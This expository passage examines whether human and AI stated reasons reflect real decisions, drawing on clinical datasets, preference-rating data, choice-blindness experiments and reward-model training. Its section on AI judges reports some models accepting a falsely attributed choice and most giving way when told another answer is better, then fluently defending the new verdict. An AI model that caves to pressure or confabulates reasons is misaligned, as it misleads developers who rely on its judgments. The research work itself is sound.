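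Hospitals have begun to use ambient scribes, AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the note. These systems work from what people said at the time, which should reduce errors of memory, but they cannot record a reason that nobody voiced. Clinicians in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, reported that the system captured the reasoning behind their questions poorly. Several began to say more of their observations aloud. Some thought this made their consultations clearer, while others found it disruptive.

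Talking for the software's benefit could change a doctor's decisions, as explaining a choice can change it in other tasks. She may also leave out suspicions she does not want the patient to hear. Gamborg and colleagues met this problem in Denmark and let the doctors add such thoughts after leaving the patient.

A doctor may approve an AI draft without having had the thoughts it contains. Bracken and colleagues interviewed junior doctors who had tried an ambient scribe in simulated ward rounds. The doctors said that someone would have to check every note, and they had noticed slips such as "axial dressing" for Aquacel, a brand of wound dressing. A plausible but wrong reason would be harder to spot than a misspelt product name. In the choice blindness experiments, many people accepted and defended opinions they had never expressed, so some doctors might well sign a note that gives the wrong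 reason. An experimenter could test this by changing the stated reason in a few drafts and counting how often doctors corrected it.

### Who wrote the reasons in clinical datasets

*MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers developers who want models to reason like doctors a large collection of doctors' reasons, drawn from 14,489 published case reports. Doctors typically write such reports about rare or complex diseases, and they know the final diagnosis when they write. The reasons are therefore reconstructions, which hindsight may have shaped.

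Wu and colleagues then used a language model to extract the reasons from each report as a list. They had the model they planned to train rewrite these lists as continuous passages of reasoning, then trained it on the passages. In one case, the report explains why the doctors ruled out several other causes of a patient's psychosis before they diagnosed schizophrenia. A model trained on the dataset analysed the case in a passage that starts "We first considered" and goes through the alternatives one by one. The passage sounds like a doctor thinking the case through, but the model learned this style from text generated from finished reports.

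Four physicians checked 100 of the cases, partly to confirm that they matched the original reports. They couldn't tell from this whether the reports matched what the doctors had thought. Still, training on the dataset improved the models' diagnostic accuracy by an average of 29% relative to their earlier scores. A case report contains an argument for a diagnosis, and a model can learn from a good argument even if nobody thought of it while treating the patient. Case reports are less suitable for teaching a model what first made a doctor suspect the disease.

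The reasons in *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) do not come from the treating doctors either. The dataset contains 25,174 real hospital notes, but the explanations belong to 194 test cases that emergency physicians built from those notes. Each case presents the evidence in steps. At each step, two physicians independently scored how much the new evidence raised or lowered the likelihood of each possible diagnosis, and a third settled disagreements. The explanations concern these scores, not the decisions doctors made in the emergency room.

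Revealing evidence in steps should limit hindsight, because a physician scoring the first step cannot cite a scan that appears in the third. This does not work for anyone who has already read the whole file, as the person who wrote the case must have. The two physicians gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time, so an explanation of one physician's score may not fit the score they finally agreed on.

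Mehandru and colleagues did not train models on the explanations, but they tested models that could read them. Reading the explanation for the current step raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking on the final diagnosis from 70.1% to 85.6%. All seven other models they tested improved too. But Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have helped partly by directing the models to the right diagnosis. In one sample explanation, the physician writes outright that a blood clot in the lung is the least likely possibility. An explanation can raise a model's score in this way whether or not it gives the physician's actual reasons.

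A developer using such data to study how doctors decide would need to know who wrote each reason, whether that person made the decision, and whether they had already decided or learned the outcome when they wrote it.

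## Reasons written by people who compare AI answers

Public preference datasets contain tens of thousands of reasons that raters wrote about pairs of AI answers, usually after choosing one. Wu tested how well such reasons fit the choice by secretly showing raters the answer they had rejected. Wang and colleagues used a large collection of these reasons to train reward models. Neither project tested whether a reason that fits the chosen answer is why the rater chose it.

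### How HelpSteer3 collects reasons

HelpSteer3 is a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions produced the dataset's 40,476 comparisons. Raters of science answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers independently. They could search the web but not use AI tools.

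Under the instructions, a rater first scores each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and ticks boxes such as "Contains incorrect information". She then ranks the two answers. After that, she writes 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each answer and 10 to 50 words to justify the ranking. The justification must begin with the verdict, for example that Response 1 is slightly better than Response 2.

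That comment is a reason reconstructed later. The rater has probably committed to a preference even before she ranks the answers, because the instructions require the ranking to agree with her helpfulness scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier NVIDIA dataset with a similar procedure, the difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the preference between them. The instructions for that dataset did not say where in the comment to put the verdict, but about 85% of comments opened with it.

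Other parts of the form may record reasons earlier. A rater could tick "Contains incorrect information" while she is still deciding. It is harder to tell when raters wrote the longer comments. According to a companion paper, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters worked through the two answers in turn and could look at both again before finalizing their comments. Some may therefore have criticized the first answer before reading the second.

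The instructions also limit which reasons a rater can give. She has to be specific and avoid phrases such as "I think that", so she cannot write that one answer just seemed better. She is also told that length should rarely affect the ranking, except to break a tie in favour of the shorter answer. If she picked an answer because its length made it look thorough, she has an incentive to cite a different reason.

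Many raters still mentioned length or detail. The NVIDIA team searched the comments for keywords and found words about correctness in 49% of them, clarity in 50%, and length or detail in 31%. The last group includes "detailed" and "thorough", which a rater might use to praise an answer's content, so the 31% figure doesn't show how often length decided a choice.

Length may have affected the raters' choices. The team trained one reward model on the English comparisons and another on the multilingual ones, then tested both on pairs containing a good answer and a flawed one. The English model scored the good answer higher 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the flawed answer was longer. The multilingual model's rate fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Perhaps length swayed the English raters, or perhaps the better answers in their batch were usually longer,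 as in the Suez example. Reliable reasons could help a developer decide between these explanations, but the instructions discouraged raters from citing length.

Other datasets collect reasons in a different order. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) notes that researchers have typically given annotators the correct label and asked them for reasons to support it. An annotator may then be explaining a label she would not have chosen. In that study, annotators chose their own labels and marked the words that supported them. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) describes an order closer to reasons given in the moment. Annotators marked the evidence for and against a claim, then chose a label, then briefly explained their decision. The researchers had hoped to recruit annotators online, but crowd workers struggled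 with the link and the instructions, so two students and one of the researchers did the annotation.

### Do written reasons improve the labels?

Wang and colleagues, a mostly Alibaba group separate from the NVIDIA team, base their advice to ask raters for reasons on the two NVIDIA preference papers. But every rater in those datasets had to give reasons, so there is no comparison group of raters who didn't.

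The NVIDIA team attributes the high agreement between its raters to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying ratings. Removing ratings can raise agreement a great deal without changing what any rater thought. In the earlier dataset, the team measured agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The raw ratings scored 0.489, even though every rater had written reasons. Keeping only the three most similar ratings of each pair, and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart, raised the score to 0.843. Also dropping pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878.

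Having to write a comment after choosing can still affect a rater's choice, which is an example of reactivity. She may read more carefully because she knows she will have to explain herself, or change her ranking when she can't find a good reason for it.

Reasons could also improve a dataset without changing anyone's judgment. If a rater writes that an answer "has the wrong date" and a supervisor sees that the date is right, the supervisor can discard the label. The remaining labels would then be more accurate on average.

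A developer could test whether either effect is real by randomly assigning raters to label the same pairs with or without giving written reasons. Some of the pairs should have a known correct answer, because raters who expect to justify themselves might all turn to the same respectable criteria and agree more often without being right more often.

### Reasons for an answer the rater rejected

Wu applied the Lund group's choice blindness method to people who compare AI answers. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers and had to explain 10 of the choices. For four of those 10, the explanation page showed the answer the person had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

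Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. When they didn't object, their explanations were about as long as those for real choices and took about as long to write. Wu then had AI models sort all 200 explanations by the answer they described.

| What the participant wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
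| Gave a reason that fits the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fits the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Gave a reason too general to link to either | 71 | 35.5% |

In one trial, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose an answer that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, in which Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, citing the remark about Lucifer's brightness.

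The 91% figure makes the reasons look worse than they were. Participants chose before the swap, so the recorded label was still the answer they had preferred. When a participant described that answer from memory, the reason matched the label, even though the page showed the wrong answer as their choice. Only the 42 reasons that fit the swapped-in answer were clearly about the wrong one. General reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", would have been useless to a developer even without a swap.

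A participant may give a reason that fits the original answer but isn't why they chose it. Someone who writes that an answer went into more detail about Columbus may have picked it because it was longer, or because it appeared on the left.

In Wu's experiment, undetected swaps damaged some of the reasons but none of the labels, because the computer recorded each participant's choice before the page changed. Wu describes these swaps as corrupting the training signal, which confuses reasons with labels. Labels could be corrupted if the rating software let people revise a choice after explaining it, or if defending an answer they had not chosen changed their later choices, as it changed political opinions in Sweden. Wu did not test either possibility.

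The sample is also smaller than 200 trials suggests. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps, so the 18 objections came from 11 people. Wu gives a range of 86.2% to 94.2% for the true rate of undetected swaps, but that calculation treats every trial as independent, so it understates the uncertainty.

Some participants may have noticed more than they wrote. The AI models that coded detection counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly objected that this was the wrong answer, so someone who was puzzled to see the weaker answer but only criticized it counted as having missed the swap. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap when Wu questioned them afterwards.

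The two AI models that coded detection agreed perfectly, which is plausible for such a narrow question, but deciding which answer a vague sentence describes is harder. Wu checked the first round of sorting by hand, then had three more AI models review the reasons assigned to the swapped answer, which led to 13 changes. The models did not review the other groups in the same way, so this step could remove mistakes from the 42 but could not add reasons that the first round had missed. Wu acknowledges that independent human coders would make the split more trustworthy.

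Professional raters might also catch more swaps. They can often see both answers while they write, as the HelpSteer3 raters could. Wu's participants saw only one answer and had no particular expertise in the questions.

### Are AI judges more consistent?

Many developers use AI models in place of human raters, partly because a model can produce a label and a reason in seconds. Wu tested fifteen models from eight providers, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose one answer from each pair and explained why. The experimenter then replied as if the model had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate.

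Nine of the models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33% of trials. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 preferred one answer and called the other unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred the other answer, it praised that answer as focused and clear.

These rates are not comparable with the 91% for people, because the models could look up their first replies in the conversation, whereas the human participants had to remember what they had chosen. Wu made the task somewhat harder by having the models state only their choice in the first reply, without a reason. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false choice in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. Acceptance also rose significantly in three other models, but six models kept correcting the mistake almost every time.

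Disagreement had a much larger effect than a false report. In another version, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider. The models gave way in a median of 91.4% of trials. That figure covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled this version for the other two.

A developer who collects reasons from an AI judge should therefore avoid hinting at the expected verdict. Unlike Wu's human participants, a judge that follows such a hint also changes its label, and it may give a fluent reason for the new one. All fifteen models are less capable than the best ones available in late 2026, so current judges may behave differently.

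### What flipped labels do to a reward model

To see how much damage bad labels could do, Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in the 160,800 human comparisons he had used to train reward models. He then trained two kinds of small model on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

He measured how often each model scored the preferred answer higher, which is its accuracy, and by how much, which is its margin. The two can change very differently. In the Bradley–Terry formula, if answer A scores 2 points more than B, raters should prefer A about 88% of the time. Suppose someone reverses 30% of the labels at random. The share of labels favouring A becomes

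0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 ≈ 0.65

which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.6 points. A still scores higher than B, though, so a model that learns the new margin loses no accuracy on this pair. Only when half the labels are wrong does the margin vanish.

Wu's results followed this pattern. The smaller model's average margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved when about 33% were. The smaller model's accuracy fell by just 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed, so a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

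Real models also made more mistakes than the formula predicts, because they have to generalize from noisy examples. Reversing 10% of the labels changed which answer the smaller model rated higher in 11% of test pairs. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so many of these changes must have cancelled out.

Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored their picks with a model trained on the original labels. The more labels he had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and at 50% they did not improve on it at all. But even the model trained with 50% of the labels reversed gave its picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from. This had to happen, because the highest of 64 scores is never lower than the highest of the first 32.

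Which labels are wrong also matters. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu argues that choice blindness is most likely in these close cases, citing a finding that AI judges accepted a false choice more readily when their preference was weak. But in the original face experiment, people noticed swaps between similar faces about as often as swaps between very different ones.

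These findings don't show how often human raters produce wrong labels. Wu suggests the rate could be high, because his participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. But two people can disagree about a pair without either mislabelling it, and people who explain a choice badly may still have chosen well.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the damage that wrong reasons would do, since these reward models were given no reasons. To measure that damage, a researcher would have to keep the labels unchanged and replace a growing share of the reasons with ones that fit the rejected answer.

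### Scoring a model's reasons against human ones

While Wu questions whether raters' reasons can be trusted, Wang and colleagues use such reasons as the standard for judging AI models.

Wang and colleagues began with 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3. For each one, they had GPT-5 combine the comments from three raters into a single list of separate points. GPT-5 kept specific criticisms that the answers could support and dropped vague remarks, duplicates, and points on which the raters contradicted each other. Wang and colleagues used only comparisons that yielded three to seven points, with an average of 4.4. They checked 93 lists by hand and judged that these reflected what the raters had written.

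The model under test gives a verdict and up to five reasons. Another AI model compares each reason with each human point and scores the pair from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match). Each reason can count towards only one point, so a model can't earn full marks with one broad reason that covers every point.

Suppose the human list for the Suez pair has two points (a real list would have at least three): the second answer has the wrong date, and it leaves out the company that dug the canal. A model gives two reasons, which receive these scores:

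| | Human point: wrong date | Human point: company left out |
|---|---|---|
| Model: "The second answer gets the date wrong and omits the company." | 1 | 1 |
| Model: "The second answer is too short." | 0 | 0.25 |

The best one-to-one matching pairs the first reason with the date and the second with the company, for a total of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The opposite matching gives only 1 + 0 = 1. The score is the better total divided by the number of human points, or 1.25/2 = 0.625. Without the one-to-one rule, the first reason would match both points and earn a perfect score by itself.

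Wang and colleagues call the average of these scores rationale consistency:

RC = (1/N) × Σ (Sₖ / nₖ)

Here N is the number of comparisons, Sₖ is the best matching total for comparison k, and nₖ is the number of points on its human list. The measure shows how many of the human points a model finds. Wrong or irrelevant reasons do not directly lower the score, although they use up some of the model's five places.

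OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. In the example of the advertisements with a 100-character limit, o3-mini matched none of the four human points, while o3 matched three, for a score of 0.75. o3 checked the lengths and found that one answer broke the limit. It also found that the same answer never named the product, and that the better answer left out a phrase the user wanted.

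Wang and colleagues call o3-mini's behaviour "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term usually means that a model behaves well during training to keep its developers from changing its goals. Wang and colleagues mean only that a model reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Their results give no sign that o3-mini was hiding anything or had a goal to protect. They also don't establish that its stated reasons produced its verdict.

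The scores are fairly stable. Results were nearly identical whether a weaker or a stronger AI model did the matching. The ranking of models also stayed much the same on 207 creative-writing comparisons from other raters, whose form likewise put the verdict before the reasons.

### Training a model to match people's reasons

Wang and colleagues next used the human lists for training. The model writes its reasons in order of importance, followed by a verdict, and its reward is the product of a reason score and a verdict score. The verdict score is 1 if the model agrees with the human label and 0 if it doesn't. The reason score is higher when matching reasons come early:

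reason score = (1/n) × Σ P(k) × m(k)

In this formula, n is the number of human points, m(k) is 1 if the model's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of the model's first k reasons that match. If there are four human points and the model's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If its third and fourth reasons match instead, the score is (1/3 + 2/4)/4, or about 0.21.

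Both parts of the reward are necessary. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted them. Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse, and the share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share fell to almost zero.

The combined reward also improved the verdicts. The table shows accuracy on two sets of test comparisons, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

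| Model and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| 14 billion parameters, verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| 30 billion parameters, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| 30 billion parameters, verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

On the HelpSteer3 comparisons, consistency with human reasons was 25% before training. It rose to 37% with the combined reward and fell to 21% with the verdict-only reward. Little of the gain carried over to creative writing, where the combined reward raised consistency from 23.9% to 25.3% and the verdict-only reward lowered it to 16.8%. Language models trained with the combined reward model also scored higher on a set of creative-writing prompts, at 69% compared with 62% for those trained with the verdict-only one.

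An earlier attempt by the NVIDIA team to train on human reasons had been less successful. A model trained to write out a rater's comment and then the verdict scored 88.1 on a benchmark where a similar model trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. The comments seemed to help with difficult general conversations but to hurt performance in mathematics and code. The team suggests that a model may learn why an answer is better more effectively on its own than from a person's explanation, but cautions that the dataset was small and the comments had no fixed structure.

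The NVIDIA model had to imitate everything in a comment, while the Qwen models could phrase their reasons freely and earned credit for finding the same faults. This may explain why reasons helped in one project and not the other, but the projects also used different models, data and benchmarks.

It is also unclear whether the Qwen models improved because people wrote the reasons. A list of specific faults gives a model much more information about a pair of answers than a single verdict does, whoever wrote the list. Training another model on equally detailed lists written by an AI system would help separate the effect of human authorship from the effect of detail. Comparing reasons that decided a rater's choice with reasons that did not would be a harder test, and more relevant to when reasons should be collected.

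### Did the matched reasons decide the choice?

A model that reproduces a rater's reasons has found the criterion behind her choice only if she wrote down what decided it. The way raters produce these lists of reasons gives several grounds to doubt that they do this. The first is that they write most of their comments after choosing.

In the advertisement example, one of the four human points was that the better answer had left out a phrase the user wanted. That omission counts against the answer, so it cannot be why raters preferred it. But o3 earned as much credit for mentioning the omission as for mentioning that the other answer broke the limit. Because every point on a list counts equally, a model gets no extra reward for finding the one that decided the raters' preference.

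The lists also combine several people's reasons. Suppose one rater chose the Suez answer for its date, another for its detail and a third for its tone. The combined list might describe all the differences between the answers well, but it would not describe how any one rater chose.

Filtering out subjective remarks can remove the true reason. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a user claimed that Margaret Thatcher hypnotized one of her ministers. One rater preferred the second answer because it was "less subjective". GPT-5 dropped this remark as subjective and kept criticisms such as the first answer's lack of support for its claim that a minister may have felt "mesmerized". Unsupported claims are a better thing to check for, but the rater may well have been reacting to the tone.

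Keeping only specific reasons doesn't guard against confabulation either. In Wu's experiment, participants who defended the swapped answer could point to a list of steps or a fact about the night sky that was in it. Those reasons would have passed a check that the answer contains what the rater describes. When nobody swaps the answers, a rater who rereads the one she chose can find such a reason just as easily, even if it had nothing to do with her choice.

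The benchmark results cannot show whether raters' comments give the real reasons for their choices, because RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A rater may pick an answer for its length, notice a wrong date in the other answer while writing her comment, and cite the date as her reason. A model trained on her comment learns to check dates and does better on the benchmarks, even though the date played no part in her choice.

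A more direct test would be to correct the fault a rater names and ask her to choose again. HelpSteer3 contains much of the material for such a test, because the NVIDIA team had other people edit thousands of answers to fix the problems raters described. Raters could compare an edited answer with the one it originally lost to. If they still rejected it about as often as before, the faults they had named probably did not decide their choices. A rater who remembered her comment might change her choice just to be consistent with it, so new raters should judge some of the edited pairs too.

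## How a stated reason changes what a model learns

The labels in the Suez batch fit a model that goes by accuracy and one that goes by length equally well, but reasons can break this tie. A small calculation shows how much difference reasons can make, and why a false reason can mislead a model as much as a true one can correct it.

### What the labels leave open

Suppose a reward model scores an answer on two features:

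r = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Every training pair has a right, long answer and a wrong, short one, so their scores differ by w₁ + w₂, the sum of the weights on accuracy and length. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that raters will choose the right, long answer with probability σ(w₁ + w₂). If they choose it 88% of the time, the best-fitting sum is about 2, but any two weights with that sum fit equally well.

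The split matters when the model compares a short right answer with a long wrong one, because their scores then differ by w₁ − w₂.

| w₁ (accuracy) | w₂ (length) | Predicted choice of the right answer in training pairs | Predicted choice of a short right answer over a long wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
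| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Negative weights widen the range further. A model with weights of 3 and −1 penalizes length and still fits every label, but it predicts that raters will choose the short right answer 98% of the time.

Which of these models a developer gets depends on details unrelated to the raters. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If both weights start at zero, they grow at the same rate and end at 1 each. If the developer had recorded long answers as 2 instead of 1, the weight on length would grow twice as fast, and each unit of it would also count double, so length would contribute 1.6 of the 2 points and accuracy 0.4. This model would predict that raters choose the short right answer 23% of the time. Language models don't start with two labelled features, but they can also come to rely on whatever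 is easiest to detect, and length is easier to detect than a wrong date.

### How reasons divide the weight

Now suppose each rater also ticks either "accuracy" or "length" as her reason. Assume that the probability of her ticking "accuracy" equals accuracy's share of the total weight, w₁/(w₁ + w₂). For each pair in which she chose the right, long answer, training reduces

−log σ(w₁ + w₂) − λ log(share of the criterion she ticked)

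where λ sets how heavily the reasons count. The labels determine the sum of the weights and the ticks determine how to divide it. If 75% of the ticks are for accuracy, the weights come out at 1.5 and 0.5, and the model predicts that raters will choose the short right answer 73% of the time.

A developer may not need many reasons for this. With 100 ticks, the estimated share is typically off by about four percentage points, which would move the prediction from 73% to roughly 70% or 76%.

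This all assumes that raters' ticks reflect their weights, which neither the labels nor the ticks can confirm. A real reward model also has more freedom than this one. Even if it predicts scores and tags from the same internal layer, as in the robot experiment by Nayak and colleagues, it could learn to predict the tag "accuracy" from one feature of an answer and the score from another.

A more direct solution is to have raters judge some pairs in which the short answer is right and the long one is wrong. Those labels would separate the effect of correctness from that of length without relying on raters to know their own reasons. But the developer has to suspect that length matters before building such pairs, while a rater's comment can mention a feature that nobody had thought to vary.

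### Which errors cancel out

Suppose accuracy decided every choice in the batch, but each rater has a 30% chance of ticking the wrong box, independently of the others. The majority of nine raters will name the wrong criterion about 10% of the time, and the majority of 25 only about 2% of the time. A model trained on the raw ticks would give length some weight, because only 70% of the ticks are for accuracy, so it would predict that raters choose the short right answer 69% of the time instead of 88%. Random errors weaken the evidence without reversing it, and a developer who knows the error rate can correct for them.

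Errors that raters share are much worse. Suppose length decided every choice, but 80% of the raters tick "accuracy" because that seems the obvious reason to prefer an answer. The model then learns weights of 1.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for length. It predicts that raters will choose the short right answer 77% of the time, when the true rate is 12%. Collecting ten times as many comments would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centered on 77%.

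The evidence on confabulation suggests that people share many of their errors. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers all overlooked the position of the stockings, and most of the Plymouth doctors cited a family history of heart disease, though few of them noticeably used it. A developer who averaged those doctors' explanations would be confident that family history influenced their decisions, and would be wrong about most of them.

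### Agents that followed the explained feature

The calculation assumes that a model puts weight on the criterion named in its training reasons. Similarly, the object-picking agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained usually followed the one feature mentioned in their explanations. The explanations did not change the reward, and the researchers did not tell the agents how to use them.

In training, colour, shape and texture all predicted the reward perfectly, so an explanation that mentioned texture was no more correct than one that mentioned colour. Without explanations, agents preferred colour because it was the simplest feature to detect. Agents given explanations followed whichever feature the researchers had picked, even though explanations about shape or texture had to overcome the strong preference for colour.

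A rater's stated reason can help or mislead a developer, depending on whether it was her real reason. If she chose the Suez answer for its accuracy and says so, her reason can steer a model away from length. But if she chose it for its length and sincerely cites its friendly tone, her reason could steer the model towards friendliness just as effectively.

A program wrote these explanations, and in each condition it named the same feature every time. Human comments are less consistent and usually about specific details. A model has to connect "the second answer has the wrong date" with accuracy in general before the comment can help it judge an answer about chemistry.

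Lampinen and colleagues also used explanations to teach agents to find the relevant feature for themselves. In each episode, only one of three features (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward, and the agents had three practice trials in which they could change an object's features. A fourth trial, worth ten times as much, tested whether they had identified the right one. Only agents trained with explanations that named the right feature learned to experiment successfully. A researcher would also change one feature at a time to find a rater's deciding criterion.

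### Predicting reasons and reading them

The agents learned more when they predicted explanations than when they received them as input. Supplying reasons as input risks teaching a model to look for the answer in the reason. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, found signs of this in a small language model that answered multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

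Of 1,221 explanations that crowd workers had written for such questions, about 45% gave away the answer and added no background knowledge. For a question about where to find a cheap book, one explanation was just "discount shop retail shop". Another 44% neither gave away the answer nor added anything useful.

Sun and colleagues then trained the model with explanations attached to 5% of its training questions. It answered 89% of test questions correctly when they came with explanations that gave away the answer without adding knowledge, and 55% when the explanations did neither. Without explanations on the test questions, it scored 54%, slightly below the 57% of a model trained without them.

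The model could also use real information, as its accuracy rose from 41% to 60% on the 59 explanations that added knowledge without revealing the answer. But a reward model usually has to score new answers that no rater has commented on, so it gains little from learning to read comments. HelpSteer3's justifications would also make the shortcut easy, because each one has to begin with the verdict.

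### Imitating thoughts as well as actions

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, trained agents on thoughts paired with actions, a format much like a think-aloud report. The agents moved through a maze of nine rooms to complete missions such as reaching a purple box. At each step, one part of the agent generated a thought in words, and another part used that thought and what the agent could see to choose an action. Training reduced the sum of two errors:

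−2 log P(thought) − log P(action, given the thought)

These agents learned faster than agents trained on actions alone, completed more missions by the end of training, and did better on tasks unlike those they had trained on. They also outperformed agents that had nearly the same architecture but no thoughts to imitate, so their extra parameters can't explain the advantage.

Hu and Clune generated a million solutions with a hand-coded program that solves the mazes, and used fixed rules to translate its internal states into thoughts such as "open red door to explore". Each thought therefore described a goal the program was pursuing when it acted. These thoughts are close to ideal reasons given in the moment because they are complete and correct, and producing them does not disturb the decision. The experiment shows that a model can benefit from such reasons, but people may not be able to provide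 them.

To make the data more realistic, Hu and Clune inserted a random thought followed by some random actions, with a 1% chance at each step. These errors are independent, so they should mostly cancel out. The experiment did not include thoughts that were plausible but consistently wrong.

Hu and Clune propose training models on online videos in which people talk while they play games or do other tasks. They expect noise, such as requests to subscribe to a channel, and suggest that a language model could filter it out. That filter would probably keep a player's false explanation of her own move, because the explanation would be on topic. A player may also choose her words, and even her moves, with viewers in mind.

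### Human-written reasons and misleading shortcuts

Results are less encouraging when people write the reasons. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained six language models to produce a label followed by a human-written explanation, and compared them with models trained only on labels. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, certain words tend to go with certain labels, as "sleeping" and "nobody" do with contradictions. A model can use these words to predict the label without understanding the sentences, much as a reward model can exploit length.

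To detect such shortcuts, Ross and colleagues collected test items in which these words would lead a model to the wrong label. Training the smallest model with explanations raised its accuracy on these items by 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 training examples, but lowered it by 4.5 points with 10,000 examples and by 2.8 points with 100,000. Results for the other models varied, but explanations tended to help when training data were scarce and hurt when data were plentiful. Larger models generally gained more, or lost less, than smaller ones from the same family.

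The content of the explanations mattered. One of the larger models did slightly better on the difficult items with correct explanations than with none. When Ross and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each was paired with the wrong example, the model did worse than with none.

The type of explanation also mattered in a second task, answering everyday questions. With 1,000 examples, explaining why the right answer was right raised that model's accuracy by 2.2 points. Explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and cutting these explanations to a similar length didn't help. Comments on AI answers often describe faults in the rejected one, like the wrong date in the Suez pair. The result may not carry over to them, though, because comparing two answers is simpler than answering a question with five options.

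One likely reason explanations helped Lampinen's agents so much more is that those explanations named the feature to use and came from a tiny vocabulary. In the language task, by contrast, a typical explanation is that a family can't be playing in the tide and sitting down to dinner at the same time. A model can learn to write that sentence while still choosing its labels based on words such as "sleeping". The label also came before the explanation, which may weaken the explanation's influence. The largest of these models had 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

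People can also explain a label by marking the words that support it. A developer can then add a penalty during training that pushes the model's attention (the weight it gives each word) towards the marked words. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison missing from earlier work, in which attention was directed to randomly chosen words instead. On ordinary datasets, random words often improved performance as much as the marked ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the penalty mainly adds noise, which stops a model from memorizing a small training set. If so, many apparent benefits of human reasons don't come from the content of those reasons.

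They found an exception when they planted a shortcut. They took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in some of them, ending sentences in positive reviews with exclamation marks and sentences in negative reviews with question marks, so that a model could predict the sentiment of those reviews from punctuation alone. The table shows the results for two language models, BERT and DeBERTa, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model classified every review correctly. The results for each model are for a version of the penalty that had worked well on ordinary film reviews.

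| Model and share of training reviews altered | Test reviews | No penalty | Random words | Words people marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 75% | Normal punctuation | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| BERT, 25% | Punctuation reversed | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| BERT, 75% | Punctuation reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, 75% | Punctuation reversed | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Marked words helped most where the labels were ambiguous, as they are in the Suez batch, but they did not remove the shortcut. With 75% of the training reviews altered, BERT learned enough about sentiment to classify normal reviews fairly well, yet it still followed the punctuation almost every time punctuation and sentiment conflicted. A developer who tested it only on normal reviews might conclude that the human reasons had solved the problem.

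### Does a model use the criterion it states?

A model trained on reasons usually learns to state them, but it may not base its answers on them. One can check by changing the feature it gives as its reason and seeing whether its answer changes, as one would with a rater.

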